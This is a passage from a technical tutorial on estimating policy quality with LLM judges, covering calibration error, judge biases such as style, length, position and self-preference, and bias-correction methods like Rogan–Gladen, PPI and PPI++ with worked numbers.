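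Such overconfidence exaggerates one policy's lead over another but does not affect a tie. Suppose a judge always gives the response it prefers a probability of 0.9 and is right 67% of the time, whichever policy it prefers. If it prefers one policy 70% of the time, that policy's estimated win rate, which is its average score, is 0.66, but its true win rate is only 0.57. If it prefers each policy equally often, the estimated and true win rates are both 0.5.

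A low ECE doesn't protect a judge from being swayed by irrelevant features either. Lukassen and colleagues added cues such as an emotional tone or a claim that most people prefer one response, and counted how often the judges reacted wrongly, beyond the verdicts that changed by chance. The average was 11.7% for the decision model D1, whose ECE was only 0.07, and 7.8% for Solar Decide. (Solar also changed about a tenth of its verdicts when it received an identical prompt again, so its figure is less certain.)

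### Measuring calibration error with few labels

The evaluator has to estimate c(s). If the scores can take many values, the usual method is to sort the labelled items into bins of similar scores, compare each bin's average score with its average label, and average the absolute gaps.

With few labels, this estimate tends to be too high for a well-calibrated judge. Consider a perfectly calibrated judge whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If 400 labelled items fall into ten bins of 40, the mean label in a bin will typically differ from the mean score by several points through chance alone. Because the ECE ignores signs, every chance difference adds to it. The expected estimate is roughly 0.31 × √(bins/labels):

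| Labelled items | Expected ECE estimate with ten bins | True ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0 |

With 400 labels, a perfect judge would therefore appear to have a calibration error almost as large as the bias of policy A's judge. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), Roelofs, Cain and colleagues found the same problem with more realistic scores. They simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence scores resembled those of an image classifier. With 200 samples and 15 bins, its estimated calibration error was consistently large.

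Binning can also make the estimate too low, because scores that are too high can cancel scores that are too low in the same bin before the evaluator takes the absolute value. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) separates this "binning bias" from the "statistical bias" due to limited data. Using more bins reduces the binning bias but increases the statistical bias. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size, and that bins with equal numbers of items work better than bins of equal width. They also recommend estimators that subtract the expected noise or choose the number of bins from the data. *V-ECE* (2026) instead measures the error on data not used to estimate c(s), so a poor estimate of c(s) can only make the result smaller.

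The mean residual doesn't have this problem. It keeps the signs, so chance differences cancel on average, and it needs no bins. An evaluator who wants θ can therefore estimate the bias directly, without the ECE. The ECE is more useful when someone will act on individual scores, for example by sending every response below 0.3 to a person.

### Why high agreement is not enough

Evaluators often defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with human labels. When both give only 0 or 1, the disagreement rate is false accepts plus false rejects, while the bias is false accepts minus false rejects. If the agreement rate is r, the size of the bias is therefore at most 1 − r, but the bias could be in either direction.

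Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, whose main result concerns how many labels a judge can save, prove that the bias can actually reach this limit. It can be as high as 1 − r if r is at least θ, and as low as −(1 − r) if r is at least 1 − θ. Policy A meets both conditions. Its judge agrees with the labeller on 82% of responses, and so would each of these other judges:

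| Judge of policy A | Sensitivity | Specificity | Expected score | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only false accepts | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.78 | +0.18 |
| The judge in the example | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.66 | +0.06 |
| Equal shares of both errors | 0.85 | 0.775 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Only false rejects | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.42 | −0.18 |

In the worst case, a judge with agreement rate r overrates one policy by 1 − r and underrates the other by the same amount. The agreement rate alone therefore guarantees the right order only if the policies' true values differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 36 points at 82% agreement. Dorner and colleagues note that leading models often differ by only a few points, so a guarantee would require more than 99% agreement for every model compared.

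This is a worst case, and many judges with much lower agreement would rank policies correctly. In one of their simulations, the judge picked the correct answer only 60% of the time and a random wrong answer otherwise. It still preserved the order of the models almost perfectly, because its mistakes did not depend on which model it was judging.

### Judging a better model

A judge's mistakes are unlikely to be random when it judges a model better than itself. Dorner and colleagues consider yes/no questions that the judge grades against its own answers. Suppose the judge answers 80% correctly, and two stronger models answer those same questions and some others correctly, for totals of 85% and 95%. The judge marks each extra correct answer as an error, because it got that question wrong itself. It marks the models' wrong answers as correct, because they match its own. The judge therefore scores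 the 85% model at 95% and the 95% model at 85%.

The ranking reverses completely among models that are strictly better than the judge in this sense. Whenever such a model makes a mistake, the judge has made the same one and accepts the wrong answer, so the specificity is 0 and Youden's J is negative.

Dorner and colleagues illustrate the problem on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with models from 2024. GPT-4, which answers 84% of the questions correctly, judged Claude Sonnet and invented versions of it with some wrong answers corrected. Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% correctly, judged the top ten models in a public ranking from July 2024. Both judges produced rankings that differed greatly from the true order, although Llama's didn't fully reverse it. With several answer options, two models can be wrong in different ways, and real models are rarely better than the judge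 on every question. The theorem applies to newer models too, but these examples don't show how much a 2026 judge would distort a ranking of 2026 models.

The problem is also smaller when judging is easier than answering. For example, a judge can run a program and check whether it passes the tests, even if the judge couldn't have written the program.

### Known sources of judge bias

A judge's errors distort a comparison between policies when they depend on a feature that is more common in one policy's responses than in the other's. Suppose markdown formatting raises a judge's acceptance rate by 10 percentage points but has no effect on the labels. If one policy uses markdown in 80% of its responses and another in 20%, the first policy's acceptance rate rises by 8 points and the second's by 2. The resulting 6-point advantage is larger than the true difference between policies A and B.

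**Style.** In *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), five judges compared pairs of responses with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown more often than prose by 76 percentage points, and GPT-4o by 10. Two people compared 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average, so readers may have a slight preference for it too. If the labeller shares the judge's preference, that preference is part of θ and leaves no residual.

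Tone can matter even more. When Lukassen and colleagues used versions of the better answer rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Ordinary language-model judges from 2026 were also strongly affected. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, in which case some of the changed verdicts were reasonable.

The direction of length bias depends on the judge. Soumik tested pairs of responses in which one was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the longer version by 44 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter one by 12. There were only 50 pairs, so the result for Claude could easily be chance. But Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of their 2026 language-model judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, tended to turn against a better answer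 when it was padded. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding. A length penalty designed for older judges could therefore make newer judges' scores less accurate.

**Position bias** arises when a judge sees two responses side by side. Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order and counted the verdicts that changed, beyond those that changed when they repeated the same prompt. This excess was at most 6% for the 2026 language-model judges, 21% and 37% for two older ones, and up to 24% for the decision models. If policy A's response always comes first, A gets the whole benefit of any preference for the first position. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes this advantage, but verdicts that depend only on position still pull the win rate toward one half.

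**Self-preference.** A judge may score its own responses higher than other models' because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a trusted "gold" judgement of each response from the judge's score. The average difference is the bias defined at the start of this section, with the judge as the policy.

Most of the apparent self-preference may have other causes. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose ingredients for a story and then rate one another's choices on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-5.5 rated its own choices 0.86 points higher than the other models' choices. But after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the average self-preference was close to zero. Labels did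 have an effect. Choices described to the judge as "your own selection" scored 0.29 to 0.57 points higher than when they were described as another model's, whichever model had made them. Evaluators can avoid that effect by not telling the judge who wrote a response.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a judge preferred its own answer when that answer was wrong or worse than another model's. They then replaced the judge's answer with a similarly bad one from a third model. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference also appeared with the third model's answer, which suggests that the judge was mostly unsure which answer was right. Some real self-preference remained. On MMLU questions it had got wrong, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answer an average probability of 62%, 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

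This distinction helps explain a judge's behaviour, but it does not affect the bias in θ. Accepting a wrong answer raises the average score by the same amount whether the judge recognised its own output or couldn't solve the question.

### Using several judges

Averaging several judges' scores reduces the noise in individual verdicts, but the bias of the average is the average of the judges' biases. A panel can reduce bias if some judges are too generous and others too strict. If they all make the same mistakes, averaging doesn't remove the bias, and their agreement makes the wrong answer look more reliable.

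There is some evidence that judges share mistakes. Lukassen and colleagues found that irrelevant cues changed the verdicts of the decision models and the 2026 language models on largely the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two groups' prompt effects. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a shared error in a simpler task, rating how wordy a response is. The judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with the response's actual length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Adding more judges of the same kind would reproduce that reliance on length, which only comparison with the human ratings reveals.

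## Correcting with the judge's measured error rates

Policy A's judge accepts 66% of the responses, although only 60% are good. An evaluator who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can calculate the 60% from the 66%. Epidemiologists do the same when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Their formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of the share of people with the disease.

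### Working back from the acceptance rate

The judge accepts good responses at the rate q1 and bad ones at the rate 1 − q0, so its expected acceptance rate is

p = q1θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ) = (1 − q0) + Jθ

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1)/J

The numerator is the acceptance rate minus 1 − q0, the rate that a policy with no good responses would get. Dividing by J then restores the differences that the judge shrinks. For policy A, this gives (0.66 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60 = 0.60.

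The evaluator has to estimate all three inputs: p from the judged set, and q1 and q0 from the labelled set. The estimate of q1 is the share of the m1 good labelled responses that the judge accepts, and the estimate of q0 is the share of the m0 bad ones that it rejects. For policy A, m1 is about 240 and m0 about 160. The corrected estimate is slightly biased because the formula divides by an estimate, but for policy A the bias is only −0.0008, according to an approximation derived by Lee and colleagues.

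Some inputs give impossible results. If A's judge accepted only 25% of another policy's responses, the estimate would be (0.25 − 0.30)/0.60, or about −8%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that no true value is compatible with these inputs. Either chance has distorted the estimates, or the judge's error rates are different on the new responses. Lee and colleagues' code replaces estimates below 0 with 0 and those above 1 with 1, so an evaluator should look at the unclipped estimate first.

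### The variance of the corrected estimate

Errors in all three inputs carry over into the result. When the two sets are independent, the variance is approximately

Var = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² q1(1 − q1)/m1]/J²

The first term is the sampling error of the judge's acceptance rate. The second comes from estimating the specificity and matters more when the policy produces many bad responses. The third comes from estimating the sensitivity. Dividing by J² magnifies all three, multiplying the variance by 2.8 for policy A, whose J is 0.60.

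| Input | Estimated from | Contribution to the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate p | 10,000 judge scores | 0.00006 |
| Specificity q0 | 160 bad responses | 0.00058 |
| Sensitivity q1 | 240 good responses | 0.00038 |
| Total | | 0.00102 |

The standard error is 0.032, so the 95% interval is about ±0.063. The mean of the 400 labels had an interval of ±0.048, so the corrected estimate is less precise despite using an additional 10,000 judge scores. It is about as precise as the mean of 235 labels. Even an unlimited number of judge scores would only reduce the margin to ±0.061, because nearly all the uncertainty is about the judge's error rates.

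The estimate is worse because the formula uses the labels only to measure those rates. The 400 labelled items are a random sample, so their mean is itself a good estimate of θ, but the formula doesn't use it. The formula would give the same answer if the evaluator had deliberately picked 240 good and 160 bad responses, in which case the label mean would carry no information about the policy. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, also consider maximum likelihood, which chooses the values of θ, q1 and q0 that make all the observed data most probable. This method does use the label mean, and by their variance formula it would narrow policy A's interval to ±0.038. They also prove that, with a random labelled set, subtracting the judge's average error gives a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples.

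An evaluator who treats the estimated error rates as exact would keep only the first term of the variance. Policy A's interval would then be about ±0.015 and would contain the true value only 37% of the time.

### An interval for small labelled sets

The variance formula has the same weakness as the Wald interval. If a judge correctly rejects all 20 bad responses in a labelled set, its estimated specificity is 1 and the second term becomes 0.

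Lee and colleagues use an interval that Lang and Reiczigel published in 2014 to deal with this. For a 95% interval, the steps are:

1. Add one correct and one incorrect verdict to the good labelled responses, and do the same for the bad ones. The specificity estimated from 20 bad responses becomes 21/22, or 0.955, instead of 1.
2. Add 1.92 acceptances and 1.92 rejections to the judged set.
3. Recalculate θ and its standard error from the adjusted figures.
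4. Shift the centre of the interval by 2 × 1.96² × [θ q1(1 − q1)/m1 − (1 − θ) q0(1 − q0)/m0], again with the adjusted figures.
5. Go 1.96 standard errors to either side, and cut off anything below 0 or above 1.

For policy A, the shift is −0.002 and the interval runs from 0.536 to 0.663, almost the same as without the adjustment. The adjustment matters more with a few dozen labels, or when a judge makes very few mistakes of one kind.

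### When the judge is barely better than chance

When J is 0, the judge's acceptance rate contains no information about θ and the formula divides by zero. The estimate becomes unstable well before J reaches 0. The table assumes a true value of 0.60, 400 random labels, 10,000 judge scores, and equal sensitivity and specificity.

| Sensitivity and specificity | J | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | ±0.026 |
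| 0.90 | 0.8 | ±0.039 |
| 0.80 | 0.6 | ±0.067 |
| 0.70 | 0.4 | ±0.115 |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | ±0.245 |

If J is 0.2, its estimate has a standard error of 0.05, so the estimate could come out at 0.1 or 0.3. The evaluator would then divide by half or one and a half times the correct number.

Real judges can be this weak. Chen and colleagues took human votes on about 400 to 500 comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and each of three other models, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the same pairs of responses. J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. They treated a random 10% of the votes as the labelled set and repeated this 1,000 times. The 90% Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate, but on average they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. The 40 to 50 labelled votes alone, without a judge, would give an interval about 0.25 wide.

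### When the correction beats the labels alone

Lee and colleagues ask when it is better to spend m labels on measuring a judge's error rates than on estimating θ directly. They assume that the judge's scores are free and unlimited. In large samples, the correction has the lower variance if

θ(1 − θ)J² ≥ (1 − θ) q0(1 − q0) + θ q1(1 − q1)

This condition holds exactly when the correlation ρ between judge scores and labels is above 0.71. The corrected estimate's variance is (1 − ρ²)/ρ² times that of the label mean, so the correction helps only above that threshold. Policy A's judge has a correlation of 0.62, which makes the variance 1.6 times as large. With that judge's error rates, no value of θ would satisfy the condition.

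If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed 0.854 before the correction can beat using the labels alone. At 0.90, the correction is better for true values between 0.17 and 0.83. Outside that range, the estimate from the labels alone already has low variance, while the judge's error rate on the more common kind of response is still hard to measure precisely.

The researchers estimated the error rates of seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' responses. All the comparisons involved an old model, Alpaca-13B. None of the judges met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On another test, AlpacaEval, even the small GPT-4.1-mini met it when judging GPT-4's win rate. Whether a correction is worthwhile therefore depends on the task as well as the judge, and a pilot sample is a better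 guide than the judge's reputation.

### When the raw score is closer

Correction removes bias but adds variance, so it can increase the mean squared error. Veterinary epidemiologists face the same choice when they test animals for disease, and Greiner (2003), in *A decision criterion for the application of the Rogan-Gladen estimator*, proposed a criterion for prevalence studies. The two example policies fall on opposite sides of the line:

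| Mean squared error | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 0.0036 | 0.0006 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.0010 | 0.0009 |
| Mean of 400 labels | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |

For policy B, the judge's bias is only −0.024, and correcting it adds more error from variance than it removes from bias. Reporting the raw score is still a poor choice, because its 95% interval would contain B's true value in only about one evaluation in 700.

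On average, the correction puts the two policies in the right order. Suppose the evaluator tests them on separate prompts, labels 400 responses from each, and estimates the judge's error rates separately for each policy. Edwards and colleagues recommend separate estimates for each group in a comparison unless there is reason to think the rates are the same. The corrected scores then put B first about 82% of the time, whereas the raw scores almost never do. The label means alone would put B first about 88% of the time.

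### Tests on simulated and real data

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with policy A's error rates, using 1,000 judge scores and 200 labels split evenly between good and bad responses. They repeated this 10,000 times at each of 21 true values from 0 to 1. The Lang–Reiczigel interval had close to 95% coverage at every value, as it did with three other pairs of error rates and with 500 labels. But at a true value of 0.60, the variance formula implies an interval of about ±0.097, wider than the ±0.068 for the mean of 200 random labels.

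Their test on real data used Chatbot Arena votes on six models from around 2023, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. In each of 100 trials, a random 10% of the votes served as the labelled set. The correction reduced the average bias for every model, and coverage ranged from 95% to 99%. Some of the excess over 95% probably arose because the votes that defined the true win rate and the comparisons the judge scored came from the same fixed pool, so most of the sampling error that the interval allows for was absent.

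Correcting a judge didn't always improve the ranking of the six models. The researchers counted how often the estimated order matched the order from human votes exactly:

| Judge | Labelled share | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

Ranking the models by GPT-4.1's raw scores already gave nearly the right order. With few labels, correcting each model's score added enough noise to swap some of them. Some swaps were to be expected, because two of the models had win rates of 0.358 and 0.300, while the intervals in the main test were roughly ±0.09 to ±0.13. With more labels, the correction helped GPT-4.1 too. Corrected scores are therefore not necessarily better for ranking policies, especially if the judge makes similar mistakes on all of them.

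### Choosing good and bad items to label

Because the formula ignores the labelled set's mean, that set doesn't need the same mix of good and bad responses as the policy produces. Lee and colleagues use this freedom to shorten the interval. Their procedure starts with a pilot of, for example, ten good and ten bad responses, which gives rough estimates of q1 and q0. It then divides the full budget so that

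m0/m1 ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q0)/(1 − q1)]

The evaluator labels more bad responses if the judge often accepts them, and more good responses if the judge accepts most responses overall. In simulations, this gave shorter intervals than labelling equal numbers of each.

The advantage over a random sample is much smaller. For policy A, the rule gives 211 good and 189 bad responses, and the interval shrinks from ±0.063 to ±0.061. The rule is an approximation for judges with few errors. The exact optimum has the ratio

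m0/m1 = (1 − θ)√[q0(1 − q0)] / θ√[q1(1 − q1)]

When sensitivity and specificity are equal, this ratio is (1 − θ)/θ, which is what a random sample gives on average. If policy A's true value were 0.90 with the same judge, an equal split would give ±0.064, and the rule and a random sample would both give about ±0.054.

The rule is also hard to apply in practice, because the evaluator doesn't know which responses are bad before labelling them. To find 189 bad responses from policy A, an expert would have to read about 470, and an evaluator who has 470 random labels should use all of them. Choosing items by the judge's verdict doesn't solve this, because it changes the measured error rates unless the evaluator weights the items to compensate. The rule is most useful to someone who already has many responses of known quality and only needs to run the judge on them.

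### More than two grades

The same approach works for a judge that assigns several grades. The evaluator needs the confusion matrix C, whose entry in row a and column b is the probability that the judge gives grade a to a response whose true grade is b. The judge's grade frequencies are C times the true frequencies, so multiplying them by the inverse of C recovers the true frequencies.

With six grades, the correction requires estimating 30 separate probabilities. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 items, 200 labels and a judge that avoided the extreme grades, as a reviewer of conference papers might. The true number of "weak accept" items was 250. The judge gave this grade to about 312, and the corrected estimate was 265. The correction helped little for "weak reject". The true number was 300, the judge's count was 322 and the corrected estimate was 280.

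Correcting the full matrix also didn't help with the average grade. On a scale from 1 to 6, their figures give a true mean of 3.55, a raw mean of 3.55 and a corrected mean of 3.57. The judge lowered high grades and raised low ones by similar amounts, so the errors cancelled in the average. Correcting the full matrix makes sense when someone needs the distribution of grades, such as the share of responses in the worst category.

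### Rare failures seen through a judge

Safety evaluators often use a judge to flag failures. Sensitivity is then the share of failures that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless responses that it leaves unflagged.

Suppose a policy fails on 0.1% of prompts, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99. The judge flags 0.90 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 99.9%, or about 1.1% of responses. That is about eleven times the true failure rate, and about nine in ten of the flags are wrong.

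With exact error rates, the correction gives the right failure rate, (0.0109 − 0.01)/0.89 = 0.001. But the evaluator has to estimate the specificity. If they estimate it from 400 harmless responses, the judge will wrongly flag about four, and the uncertainty in that count alone gives the corrected failure rate a margin of about ±1.1 percentage points. The estimated failure rate is 0.66% if the judge flags two of the 400, and −0.46% if it flags six. Even if the flagged rate were known exactly, the estimate would be negative more than a third of the time.

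Labelling 400 random responses without a judge would be more informative, because finding no failures among them would put the rate below 0.75%. To narrow the correction's margin to ±0.05 points, the evaluator would need about 190,000 harmless responses.

Edwards and colleagues show the same problem in a medical example. Of 225 pregnant women in a survey, 12 tested positive for HIV, or 5.3%. The estimate of the test's specificity came from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. About 80% of the variance came from those 32 people. If that one person had tested negative, the corrected prevalence would have been 5.7%.

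Normal approximations are also unreliable when the estimate depends so heavily on a handful of false alarms. Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem when estimating how many people had COVID-19 early in the pandemic. They warn that both large-sample intervals and the ordinary bootstrap may be invalid in such cases, and they developed intervals that are valid at any sample size.

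A better use of labels is to check the flagged responses. Precision is the share of flags that are real failures, and the failure rate equals

θ = flagged rate × precision/sensitivity

If the judge screens 10,000 responses, it flags about 109. An expert who reads the flagged responses will find about nine real failures. Dividing nine by the judge's sensitivity of 0.90 gives an estimate of ten failures in 10,000, or 0.1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.19%. This takes only about 109 labels and doesn't require an estimate of the specificity.

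The remaining weakness is the judge's sensitivity, which evaluators can't measure from the flagged responses because those exclude the failures the judge missed. In this example, there is about one missed failure among 9,891 unflagged responses, so a random check would almost never find it. Evaluators can test the judge on failures they construct, but real failures may be harder to recognise. If the judge caught only 45% of real failures, the nine confirmed failures would imply a failure rate of 0.2%. Whatever the sensitivity, at least 0.09% of the 10,000 responses were failures, because nine were confirmed.

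## Correcting with the judge's average error on labelled items

The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses policy A's 400 labels only to measure the judge's error rates. An evaluator can instead use the same labels to measure the judge's average error and subtract it from the judge's average score. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed this idea into a general method, usually called PPI.

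### Adding the mean residual

The estimate is the judge's average score on the judged set plus the mean residual on the labelled set:

θ̂ = S̄(judged) + [Ȳ(labelled) − S̄(labelled)]

For policy A, the judge accepts about 66% of the judged set and the mean residual is about −0.06, so the estimate is about 0.60. The proof that it is unbiased takes two lines:

E[θ̂] = E[S] + (E[Y] − E[S])

= E[Y] = θ

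The proof requires the labelled and judged items to come from the same population, but it doesn't require an accurate judge. Random numbers in place of the judge's scores would also give an unbiased estimate, though a less precise one.

The two sets are independent, so their variances add:

Var(θ̂) = Var(S)/n + Var(Y − S)/m

The judge is wrong about 18% of policy A's responses, so the residual's variance is 0.18 − 0.06² = 0.176, compared with 0.24 for the labels. The variance of the estimate is then 0.000022 + 0.000441 = 0.00046, which gives a 95% interval of ±0.042. The labels alone gave ±0.048 and Rogan–Gladen ±0.063. The evaluator would need about 520 labels for the same precision without a judge.

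Labels and scores don't have to be 0 or 1. The correction doesn't divide by J, so the estimate doesn't become unstable when the judge is weak. It can still be less precise than an estimate that ignores the judge. For example, if A's judge scored items by coin flip, the residual's variance would be 0.49 and the interval would be ±0.069.

### Weighting the judge

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this problem by adding a weight λ, which controls how much the judge's scores count:

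θ̂(λ) = Ȳ(labelled) + λ[S̄(judged) − S̄(labelled)]

Setting λ = 1 gives PPI and λ = 0 gives the mean of the labels. The bracket has an expected value of zero, so the estimate is unbiased for any λ that the evaluator fixes in advance. Its variance is

Var(Y)/m + λ²Var(S)(1/m + 1/n) − 2λCov(Y, S)/m

The derivative with respect to λ is 2λVar(S)(1/m + 1/n) − 2Cov(Y, S)/m. Setting it to zero gives the best weight,

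λ* = Cov(Y, S)/[(1 + m/n)Var(S)]

If the judge's scores have no covariance with the labels, the best weight λ* is 0 and the estimate is the label mean. At the best weight, the estimate's variance is the label mean's variance multiplied by 1 − ρ²/(1 + m/n), where ρ is the correlation between scores and labels.

For policy A, the covariance is 0.144 and the variance of the scores is 0.224, so λ* is 0.62 and the interval is ±0.038, about as precise as the mean of 635 labels. If the evaluator tests policy B the same way on separate prompts, B gets the higher estimate about 93% of the time, compared with 88% for the label means and 82% for Rogan–Gladen.

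When the judge gives only 0 or 1, Cov(Y, S)/Var(S) is the share of good responses among those the judge accepts minus the share among those it rejects. For policy A, this difference is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. PPI without a weight improves on the labels alone only if the difference is above one half, or above a slightly higher threshold when the judged set is finite. The table uses the same judges as the earlier Rogan–Gladen table, with a true value of 0.60, 400 random labels and 10,000 judge scores. The labels alone give ±0.048 in every row.

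| J | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ at the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | ±0.026 | ±0.024 | ±0.023 |
| 0.8 | ±0.039 | ±0.032 | ±0.030 |
| 0.6 | ±0.067 | ±0.045 | ±0.039 |
| 0.4 | ±0.115 | ±0.054 | ±0.044 |
| 0.2 | ±0.245 | ±0.062 | ±0.047 |

In one simulation, Angelopoulos and colleagues drew labels from a normal distribution and added noise to them to make predictions. When the noise had the same standard deviation as the labels, PPI did no better than the labels alone, but PPI++ did clearly better than both. The formula gives one half as the best λ in this case, which halves the variance. When the noise's standard deviation was twice as large, PPI++ gave almost the same interval as the labels alone, while PPI's was about twice as wide.

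### An older idea

The weighted estimate uses a control variate, a technique for reducing noise in simulations. The evaluator finds a quantity that has a known expected value and tends to err in the same direction as the estimate, then uses that quantity's observed error to correct the estimate. Here the quantity is the difference between the judge's averages on the two sets. Its expected value is zero, so any difference suggests that the labelled sample is unusually easy or hard.

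Suppose 62% of policy A's 400 labelled responses are good, and the judge accepts 69% of those 400 but only 66% of the judged set. The labelled sample seems to contain too many responses that the judge accepts. PPI subtracts the whole difference, which gives 0.62 − 0.03 = 0.59. PPI++ subtracts 62% of the difference, which gives 0.601.

Survey statisticians have used the same formulas for decades. Angelopoulos and colleagues identify their estimate of a mean as the "difference estimator" from that field. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds that PPI++ corresponds to survey statistics' generalized regression estimator, and that Chaganty and colleagues proposed a largely identical method in 2018. The older literature's advice, including its warnings about small samples, therefore applies here too.

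### The lowest possible variance

Chen and colleagues use the efficient influence function to examine whether another estimator could do better than PPI++ with the same data. An influence function describes how far each item moves an estimate away from the truth in a large sample, and its variance divided by the number of items is the variance of the estimate. The efficient influence function has the smallest variance that any well-behaved estimator can achieve without further assumptions.

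If c(S) is the mean label of the responses with score S, and π is the fraction of items with a label, each item contributes

c(S) − θ, plus (Y − c(S))/π if the item has a label

For policy A, an unlabelled response that the judge accepts contributes 0.82 − 0.60 = 0.22. One item in 26 has a label, so a labelled response that the judge accepts and the expert rejects contributes 0.22 − 26 × 0.82, or about −21. The labelled residuals account for about 98% of the variance, so additional judge scores hardly reduce it at this point.

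The matching estimator replaces every judge score with the mean label of the labelled items that received that score. For a judge that gives only 0 or 1, this means multiplying the judge's acceptance rate by the share of accepted responses that are good, and adding the same product for rejected responses:

θ̂ = p̂ ĉ(1) + (1 − p̂) ĉ(0)

Maximum likelihood leads to the same formula. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI++ with the best λ has the same variance in large samples, because a straight line can always pass through two points, here c(0) and c(1). Without extra assumptions, no other method that uses only these labels and 0/1 scores can improve more than negligibly on ±0.038 for policy A. With a five-point scale, a straight line may fit the mean labels badly, and a more flexible map from scores to labels can do better.

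### The comparison with Rogan–Gladen

Chen and colleagues prove that even unweighted PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen. They assume that labelling is random, labels and scores are 0 or 1, samples are large, J is above 0, and both methods use the same labelled set.

If policy A's judge reversed all its verdicts, J would be −0.60. Rogan–Gladen would still give ±0.063, because dividing by a negative J reverses the verdicts again, but PPI would give ±0.086. PPI++ would choose a λ of −0.62 and still reach ±0.038. However, *Regression for the Mean* (Eyre and Madras, 2024) notes that an open-source implementation of PPI++ restricts λ to values between 0 and 1, so it would set λ to 0 and ignore this judge.

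Rogan–Gladen can also give a narrower interval than PPI if someone has already measured the judge's error rates on many thousands of similar responses. With exact rates, its interval for policy A would be ±0.015. The summary of the 2026 conference version by Chen and colleagues describes the PPI approach as "often, though not always" more reliable for the same labelling budget.

In the simulations, the judges had sensitivities and specificities between 0.6 and 0.8, and the evaluator had labels for about 20, 100 or 200 of the 2,000 items. The intervals for all the corrected estimates had close to their nominal coverage of 90%, except that Rogan–Gladen's were too wide when labels were scarce. With the weakest judges, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

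The researchers describe PPI++ intervals as typically 35–55% narrower than PPI intervals. With 100 labels, their variance formulas give a reduction of about that size when the true value is 0.1 or 0.9, but only 12–24% when it is 0.5. For policy A, the reduction is 10%.

On the human votes about Claude Opus 4, the average widths of the 90% intervals were:

| Method | Average width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
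| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 | 100% |
| PPI | 0.35–0.44 | Slightly above 90% |
| PPI++, maximum likelihood, efficient estimator | 0.27–0.30 | Close to 90% |

This is a large improvement over Rogan–Gladen, but even the narrowest of these intervals is wider than the roughly 0.25 that the labelled votes alone would give. With judges this weak and so few labels, the evaluators would have done at least as well using only the labels.

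### Estimating λ from few labels

An evaluator usually has to estimate λ from the labelled set. The *PPI++* paper describes intervals that "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data", but the proof is for large samples. Mani and colleagues point out that if there are too few labels to estimate the mean reliably, there may also be too few to tell whether the judge is any good.

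If the judged set is unlimited and labels and scores follow a normal distribution, then by exact variance calculation PPI++ beats the label mean only when the correlation between labels and scores is above 1/√(m − 2). The threshold is higher with cross-fitting, where the evaluator splits the labelled set in two, estimates λ on each half, applies it to the other half and averages the two results.

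| Labels | Correlation needed | With cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

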